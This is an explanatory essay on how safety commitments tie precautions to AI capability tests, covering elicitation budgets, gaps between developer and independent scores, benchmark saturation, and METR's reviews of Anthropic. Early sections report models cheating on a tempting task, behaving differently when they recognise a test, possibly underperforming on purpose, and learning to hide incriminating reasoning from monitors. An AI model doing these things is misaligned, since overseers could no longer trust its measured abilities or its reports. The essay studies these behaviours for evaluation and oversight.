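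Even with a fixed rule, results can vary, because the wording of a prompt can change how often a model cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one change to one task. But if cheating runs count as failures, adding such a line could change a model's measured time horizon without any change in its ability.

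### Could a model fail on purpose?

Fable 5.2 behaved differently when it was told about the test. Models can also work out that they are being tested, and the worry for capability triggers is that a model might then do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter of 2025–26 says that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and that they behave better as a result. It says only that capable models may deliberately underperform on tests of ability.

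Models' awareness of being tested seems to be increasing. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to review transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the review connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit also examined conduct rather than capability, so it doesn't show that the model held back in 43% of its capability tests.

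METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it assessed GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it had another AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't holding back. The same review caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish that the test results weren't misleading.

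How much confidence this deserves depends on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. METR tested that separately by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. Monitoring was more reliable when the reasoning was more complex. The result is therefore more encouraging for detecting elaborate schemes than for detecting deliberate underperformance, since getting an answer wrong on purpose may take very little reasoning.

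The method also depends on developers not training the model's reasoning to look harmless. If a company trains a model to avoid incriminating thoughts, the model may learn only to stop writing them down. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR credited OpenAI for not training this way. METR was even somewhat reassured by the model's rather obvious misconduct, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might simply have become better at escaping detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

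Testers can also compare results across many tests. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Comparing scores this way might reveal a model that held back on a few dangerous tasks, because it would look oddly weak on them, but would not reveal one that held back by a similar amount on every test. I therefore think the GPT-5 result is fairly good evidence about GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that the same checks would catch a more capable model.

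### What weak elicitation does to a trigger

A trigger fires late if the tests don't bring out a model's full ability. Suppose a company promises to act when a model reaches an 80% horizon of 14 hours on hacking tasks, and its testers allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt. By AISI's figures, the best models would score about two hours on this test, but they would already reach 14 hours with 50 million tokens. AISI had previously estimated that horizons measured with the smaller budget double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the company wouldn't measure a 14-hour horizon for about another 13 months.

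An old model can also cross a limit with no new training. One of the models in AISI's study had a horizon of around 40 minutes with the smaller budget and around four hours with the larger one, so it would have crossed a two-hour limit as soon as somebody ran it with the larger budget. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1, but users can look for such improvements for as long as a model is available. METR's template includes tests every six months, even if the company hasn't trained anything larger, partly to catch these improvements. The tests are of limited use for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can't withdraw it.

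The usual remedy is to set the limit below the level that causes concern, leaving a safety margin. METR's template refers to a margin but doesn't give a size. A margin based on the top of the statistical interval may be too small, because the interval reflects chance and the selection of tasks but not what the model might have done with a better setup. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Using the top of that range would have given a margin of about 2.2 times, far less than the sevenfold difference AISI found.

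A sevenfold margin would have covered the difference between AISI's two budgets, but not for long. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, they grow nearly sixfold in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, they double about every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year. The gap would almost triple every year, so if a company kept its margin at seven, its trigger would soon fire too late again. Margins work better when a model is far from being dangerous. METR could say of GPT-5 that even further incremental development was unlikely to create certain risks, and then check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had changed in any way that mattered.

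The other common remedy is a fixed testing protocol, with the same scaffold and budget for every model. This shows which of two models is stronger and prevents a developer from choosing a weak setup after seeing the results, but it doesn't keep the elicitation gap from growing. In one study, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a horizon. The limit also allowed fair comparisons between models, but AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do.

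A better rule would fix the method for choosing the budget but let the budget rise. Testers would increase it until the score stopped improving, and use the highest score for the trigger. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, they would report it as a minimum, and the company couldn't use it to show that a model was safe. AISI is developing something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets", and is trying to predict expensive results from cheaper runs. It will need these predictions because, at a billion tokens per attempt, six attempts at each of 30 week-long tasks would take 180 billion tokens.

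Where that is too expensive, testers can use the commitment to decide where to stop. Karnofsky's imagined attacker had perhaps $50,000 and six months, so a test for that danger should allow at least as much computing as such a person could buy. A test for a state's cyber operations would need far more. The price of tokens tends to fall, so $50,000 buys a longer run each year, and testers would have to repeat the test even on models that hadn't changed.

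## Do developers' figures agree with independent ones?

On average, developers' figures agree closely with independent ones, exceeding them by less than a point in two systematic comparisons. But for some models the two have differed by 10 or 15 points. The comparisons also cover only models the public can use, on a few popular tests, while the model that matters most to a commitment may be one that nobody outside the company has run.

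### Why honest testers get different scores

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch believes different settings explain the gap, but it couldn't tell which ones because testers often don't publish their prompt or their "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.

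Such differences can arise even on a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the programs that several groups use to run GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's program gives the model no general instructions and sets the temperature to 1.0, while openbench tells the model it is a helpful assistant and sets the temperature to 0.5. The two programs also word the request for an answer differently.

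Testers may also use different sets of questions. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, citing infrastructure challenges, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

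Figures can also differ because testers allowed different numbers of attempts or graded answers differently. Two testers may even have used different models under the same name, if the developer changed the model between announcing it and releasing it.

Each of these choices can be reasonable, but a developer that makes them after seeing the results can pick whichever gives the highest score. Suppose that equally defensible setups give scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five setups will be about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above, even though every score is genuine. A developer can also leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly, and comparing published scores will not reveal the omission.

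A company that wants to stay under a limit could instead report the lowest of the five. A commitment can prevent most of this by naming the setup in advance and requiring the company to disclose every run. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that an outside auditor run the tests for each launch. If the company wanted its own tools used, the auditor would run the tests once with those tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both scores.

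### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported its result on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that every model available at the time scored below 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it could do a great deal of computing on each problem.

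People soon asked whether OpenAI had seen the questions. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of them and had the solutions to all but 50. The Decoder reported that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would use them. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. Elliot Glazer, also of Epoch, thought the score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it "until our independent evaluation is complete", in a comment quoted in Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

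Epoch published that evaluation on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported, just after OpenAI released the model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives the two sets of figures and the differences behind them:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25%, with a lower bound that matched Epoch's result | About 10% |
| Model | A version from before the release | The public version |
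| Computing per problem | Much more for the higher score | Less |
| Problems | 180, from an older edition | 290, from a newer edition |

OpenAI hadn't lied, since it had also published the lower figure in December. But the higher figure got the attention, and nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap.

A commitment with a 20% threshold would have taken effect in December on OpenAI's figure and not at all on Epoch's. Both results are defensible, because OpenAI measured what it could do with its own model and a lot of computing, while Epoch measured something closer to what a customer could do. A commitment about automating research inside the company should use a figure like OpenAI's. A figure like Epoch's is a better guide to misuse by customers, as long as the test allows for how much computing a determined customer could buy.

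### How large is the usual gap?

To see whether o3 was typical, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond results with those the developers had published.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
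| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The published scores are higher for six of the eight models and average 0.7 points higher across all eight. Mistral hadn't reported a score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the average rises to 1.1 points. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

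That conclusion is fair for large exaggerations, but the comparison could not have detected small ones, because a single model's gap had to reach about four to six points to be significant. Even the seven-model average has a margin of error of about a point, so the data are consistent with both honest reporting and a habit of slightly inflating scores.

A larger comparison from March 2026, "Close, But How Close?", found an even smaller gap. Its methodology statement, *How We Built This*, describes matching thousands of scores from developers and independent testers. Where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matching results to compare. The project also excluded unusually large gaps so that data-entry errors wouldn't distort the average. That is sensible for estimating an average, but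 it might remove the cases that matter most for a trigger.

Neither study can detect whether a model was trained on the test questions, because that raises the developer's score and the independent one equally. Both studies also measured developers' behaviour when a high score was good publicity and had no regulatory consequences. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for companies whose scores are close to a limit that would delay a product.

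### What public results miss

Independent results often arrive late. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It had a figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on launch day, but its estimates came 25 days after launch for Claude Opus 4.5, about eight weeks after for GPT-5.2 and 11 weeks after for Gemini 3 Pro. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grows by about 60% in 11 weeks.

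METR also skips some releases, and it sometimes chooses a model because of a research question or out of curiosity. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks covers more models but includes some scores reported by developers, so even an independent index can reflect developers' choices.

Some of the strongest models are never released to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model called Model 2. In *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) says Anthropic was already using Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. On CoBench, an internal test made from 449 real research and engineering problems at Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical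 staff would score at least 85%. That score would make a natural trigger, but outsiders could not check whether Model 2 had reached it, because they have access to neither the test nor the model.

Leaving out internal models can also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes that reading much harder to defend.

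### What METR found inside Anthropic

The fullest outside look at such models so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on the company's scores for them.

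Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

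METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

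Outsiders can check parts of the argument. Anyone with access to the released models can rerun them on public benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so readers can judge whether "about twice" is too strong. METR also disclosed facts that count against it. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion.

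Outsiders can't check the internal models' scores or how METR weighed the hidden evidence against the benchmarks. They also can't judge METR by its predictions, the usual way to assess an expert whose reasoning is secret, because METR published no forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. That may be true, but it would also be true of almost any evidence about how a company trains its best models.

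Without such access, people have to infer a lot from a single published number. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output doesn't double the rate at which models improve, because a finished experiment may still have to wait for a training run. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had about doubled.

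### A threshold that may already have been crossed

On the same visit, METR could also check a real trigger, an early warning line in Anthropic's policy that is reached when AI makes the company's research twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's public August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

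METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning line. The public learned of this assessment about 12 weeks after the August report and just over 16 weeks after 15 July.

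METR's figure of "about twice" doesn't settle the matter, because it compares this year's pace with an earlier one, not with the pace of a company that has no AI. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. That is below the threshold of two, but AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, so the true factor would be higher. The uncertainty is too wide for a reader to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and METR, which saw the evidence, said only that a crossing was plausible.

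### Which source should a trigger use?

A trigger can rely on developers' own reports, outsiders' tests of publicly available models, or tests by evaluators the company gives special access.

| | Developer reports | Outside tests of public models | Evaluators with inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could be within days of a test | Launch day at best, often weeks later | Can begin before release, but publication may take months |
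| Coverage | Every model, though the company picks the results | Released models, and not all of those | Internal models, at companies that agree |
| Independence | None | High, unless the developer funds the test or owns the questions | Evaluators reach their own conclusions, but the company controls access |
| Public checkability | Good for released models, none for internal ones | Best, if others can get the questions | Poor where the company redacts the evidence |

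A trigger that covers internal models has to start with developers' reports, because only developers can always know these models' scores in time. Outside tests can then show whether a company generally reports its figures honestly. They do this well for released models, but a company with an accurate record on those could still understate the score of a model that nobody else can run.

Inside access fills that gap at the few companies that grant it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Apart from that report, every company-specific review and test in METR's *Updates* for 2026 concerned Anthropic or OpenAI.

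The access also depends on goodwill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. METR acknowledges another, which is that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Its record suggests it will still disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and its questions were too coarse.

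Evaluators with early access may not see the final product. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Outside tests are usually the best source for a commitment about misuse of a released model, if the company also has to report its own score before release. The evidence for a commitment about automated research will mostly be confidential, so the public will have to accept someone's verdict. The company and the evaluator could at least agree beforehand on the exact question, a date for the answer, and a rule that the company can't redact the answer. METR would then have had to say in August whether it thought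 research was going twice as fast, or that it couldn't tell.

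## What happens to a trigger when models outgrow the test?

An accurate score from an independent tester is of little use once the test is too easy. A test is saturated when models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them or shows an upper limit on their ability. Every new model will then set off a trigger whose threshold is below the scores where models cluster, and none will if the threshold is above the highest score a model can get without cheating.

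### Why high scores carry little information

Suppose that all the questions on a 100-question test are equally hard, and that a new model has twice the odds of its predecessor of getting each one right. How much the score rises depends on where it starts:

| Old score | New score | Gain | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17 points | 5 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points | 4 points |
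| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 1.4 points |

When a model starts at 50%, the improvement is more than three times the typical chance error, so a single test will usually detect it, but the same improvement from 98% is smaller than the chance error.

If a model has the same chance p of answering each of n questions correctly, the information the test provides about its ability is proportional to n × p × (1 − p). At a score of 95%, 100 questions provide only as much information as 19 questions on which the model would score 50%. At 98%, they provide only as much as about eight such questions. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so they become less informative more gradually as models improve, but eventually only a few of the hardest questions separate the best models.

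Some of those last questions can't be answered correctly because the answer key is wrong or the wording is faulty. A few bad questions hardly matter when models fail half the test, but they can account for most of the failures once models fail only a tenth.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, the exam in many academic subjects that METR included in its template, went through this whole cycle in about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, where random guessing would have earned 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4o got only 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

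About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest score a model can get without memorising wrong answers at around 93%. Only a model that had memorised mistakes in the answer key would reach a trigger set at 95%. GPT-4.1 missed 9.8% of the questions, and faulty questions could account for up to two-thirds of those misses. A trigger set at 90% would separate GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, which scored 1.5 points lower. But METR's template lists GPT-4o at 85.7%, so that model's two published scores are 3 points apart, twice the gap between the two models.

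Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, helped to create a much harder exam called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which came out in January 2025. It took less than two years for the best reported score to go from 8% to 74.2%:

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best model in the paper that introduced HLE | 8% | Full set of questions |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Text questions only |
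| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | With tools |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% | Probably without tools |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

Phan and colleagues reported the 8% in that paper, and Anthropic reported the scores for its own models. The other two figures come from Lee, who in April called Gemini 3.1 the leading model on HLE. Opus 4.6 already had a higher score with tools, so Lee was presumably comparing scores without tools. A commitment with a 50% limit would have taken effect in February if it allowed tools, but might still not have taken effect in April if it excluded them.

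HLE isn't saturated yet, but its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have already released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. Scores on the refined version therefore have far less room to rise than scores on the original did when it was new.

### How METR's tasks ran out

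A time horizon has no maximum, but METR's TH1.1 suite has no task longer than 30 hours. As models outgrow the suite, the confidence interval widens, because METR can't estimate the upper end without tasks that the model fails. Scores don't bunch below a ceiling as they did on MMLU. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

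METR (2026) released the TH1.1 suite on 29 January. In its progress report for that winter, METR described the suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

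The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is nearly ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If a company had promised to act at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could have said from this result whether it had to act, because the model could have been more than two doublings short of the limit or already past it.

No one could have settled the question soon afterwards either, because METR had no results from its harder suite, TH2, until more than six months after the warning. If the true horizon was 16 hours in May, the best models would have reached the 40-hour limit in less than five months at the recent rate, probably while METR had no reliable way to measure it.

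### Are reassuring tests running out?

As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests that could once rule out a dangerous ability, and the tests they still fail are closer in difficulty to the ability itself. Harder tests also take longer to build. Models partly saturated MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI, while it was still in development. Some evaluators expect that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

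METR's recent work supports the argument. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to establish an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment on the general trend, a little information from Anthropic, and a more open-ended task in which the model chose poor measures of success.

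Claude Mythos 5.2 was harder still to assess. METR (2026) judged it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on its performance on one task and on what Anthropic had reported. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said this judgment was uncertain.

Experiments with people are an alternative, but they have problems too. METR had been running randomised trials of how much AI speeds up software developers. By early 2026, some developers were declining to take part or leaving out work they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that the method had become unreliable and that the true speedup was probably larger than it had measured.

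Models still fail plenty of tests, including Hong's trial of Epoch's own work and METR's request for new evaluations, but people had to judge both by hand. A public trigger needs quick, automatically scored tests that outsiders can repeat, and those are the ones disappearing. Poor judgment in research doesn't show that a model is bad at hacking, so tests like these can't replace the lost ones in every field.

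If a model has a dangerous ability, no valid test will show that it doesn't. We would therefore stop getting reassuring results if the tests were too easy or if the models had become dangerous, and we can't determine which is true from the scores alone.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026. Its policy required extra precautions for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that ability, but it reported in Opus 4.6's system card that the model had "roughly reached" them.

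Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card. One task was to make low-level code for AI chips run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with a new scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one. But on the hardest SWE-bench problems, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, just short of Anthropic's 50% threshold, so that test had not yet reached its limit.

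The decision then rested mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given up to three months of work on scaffolding and similar improvements. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, several of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

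METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the risk could be substantial even if everyone chose it. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". The questionnaire began with a statement that staff's answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision. Anthropic followed up only with people who had given the more worrying answers, and one of them never directly answered the question, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

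METR still agreed that the risk was very low. One reason was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it had to decide in February.

Mowshowitz thought the release was right but objected to the reasoning, arguing that a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is far too high to count as ruling it out. Mowshowitz also wrote that every other developer's system was worse. Anthropic called the situation a "gray zone" and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

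Later in the year Anthropic used other kinds of evidence. In July, it relied partly on Claude Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk. That comparison can't show that a model is low risk if it is stronger than all earlier ones. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy that took effect the same month defines the threshold by the pace of progress.

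### What a longer test costs

Harder tasks could extend the test, but people have to be timed on them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With two people on each of 50 such tasks, the timing alone would take 16,000 hours (about eight years of full-time work for one person) and cost at least $800,000.

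A large AI company could easily afford this. Finding experienced programmers who can spend four weeks on a test is harder, and Lee expects many would have to leave their jobs to do it. The expert time needed also grows with the horizon. It would increase about tenfold a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and each new suite needs the same number of tasks near the limit of what models can do.

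A new suite also reopens the question of where to set the limit. A 160-hour task that leaves out colleagues and changing goals represents something narrower than a month of work, but if the designers include them, a program can no longer score the result. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that testers publish diagnostic plots whenever a suite is extended to longer tasks, so that readers can check whether human time still predicts how hard a task is for an AI.

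Whoever sets the new limit will probably know how current models score on the new test, so a developer has a reason to argue for a limit just above its own model's result.

### Naming the next test in advance

A commitment could require the trigger to move to HLE-Diamond once any model passes 80% on HLE. This would stop a developer from looking for a convenient replacement after seeing its results.

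But nobody can set a sensible limit on a test that models haven't taken, and a replacement may not be ready when the old test stops being useful. GPT-4 was already within seven points of MMLU's practical ceiling in 2023, and HLE didn't appear until January 2025. A commitment could require testers to run both tests while the old one still separates models. They would have to start early, because the best score with tools on HLE rose by 21 points in the nine months to November 2026.

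### Converting old scores into new ones

Testers could instead run the same models on the old and new tests and work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old limit. In principle, this keeps the original limit, so nobody has to negotiate a new one.

Converting a limit from an old test to a new one is reliable only where both tests distinguish between the same models, and a saturated test no longer distinguishes between the strongest ones. Conversion is difficult even between two similar suites, such as METR's TH1 and TH1.1. The new tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon by about 10% and GPT-5's by 57%. A four-hour limit on TH1 would become 4.4 hours on TH1.1 if the conversion followed Opus 4.5 and 6.3 hours if it followed GPT-5. An average over many models would be more stable, but METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 TH1 models. METR says it left out the rest because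 some were no longer available, some needed major scaffold changes, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

Estimates of a model's horizon can be much further apart beyond the range of the old test. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted Mythos Preview's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. The formula accounted for almost 98% of the variation in METR's horizons for 14 earlier reasoning models, and it put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours. Another conversion, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, put it at 87 hours. A 40-hour limit would be crossed under the second forecast but not the first, and a close fit to older models does little to show which forecast is right.

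### Counting saturation as crossing

The strictest rule would count a model as having crossed the threshold once the agreed test can no longer show that it hasn't. A developer then couldn't benefit from poor tests and would have a strong reason to pay for better ones. The rule also follows from Mowshowitz's point that ruling out an ability takes more than thinking it unlikely.

The rule would cause many false alarms, because models can saturate a test long before they become dangerous. Leading models had little room left to improve on MMLU by 2024, but nobody thinks they could automate AI research then. The result would also depend on the quality of the test. A benchmark with many faulty questions might never count as saturated, because no model could get close enough to 100% without having seen the answer key.

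A better definition would count a model as having crossed the limit if the top of its confidence interval is above it. With a 40-hour limit, Opus 4.6 would have crossed in February, because its interval reached 66 hours. If its central estimate of 12 hours was right, that would have been about six months early. Even this definition can give odd results. With a 60-hour limit, Opus 4.6 would have crossed but Mythos Preview, the stronger model, would not have, because its interval reached only 55 hours.

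Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what the trigger requires the company to do. Anthropic's policy required a certain level of security, which the company already had in place, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard for Opus 4.6 anyway, so presuming that the model had crossed the threshold would have required little more of the company. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the company's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. A halt would be much harder to justify if the only reason for it was that a test could no longer measure the model's abilities.

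For a response that drastic, the commitment could set a deadline for the developer to produce a harder test that the model fails. The threshold would be presumed crossed only if the developer missed the deadline. METR took more than six months after its warning about TH1.1 to get results on TH2, so a developer with a three-month deadline would need to start work on the next test well before models outgrew the current one.

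## Is a change in trend a better trigger than a fixed score?

A fixed limit on one test is useful only while the test itself is. Developers could instead place every model on a single scale with no ceiling, follow the trend, and act when progress speeds up. This approach is especially well suited to the danger of AI accelerating AI research, because that danger is itself a change in the rate of progress. It works badly on its own for weapons and hacking, because models can become dangerous in those areas while progress stays steady.

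### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

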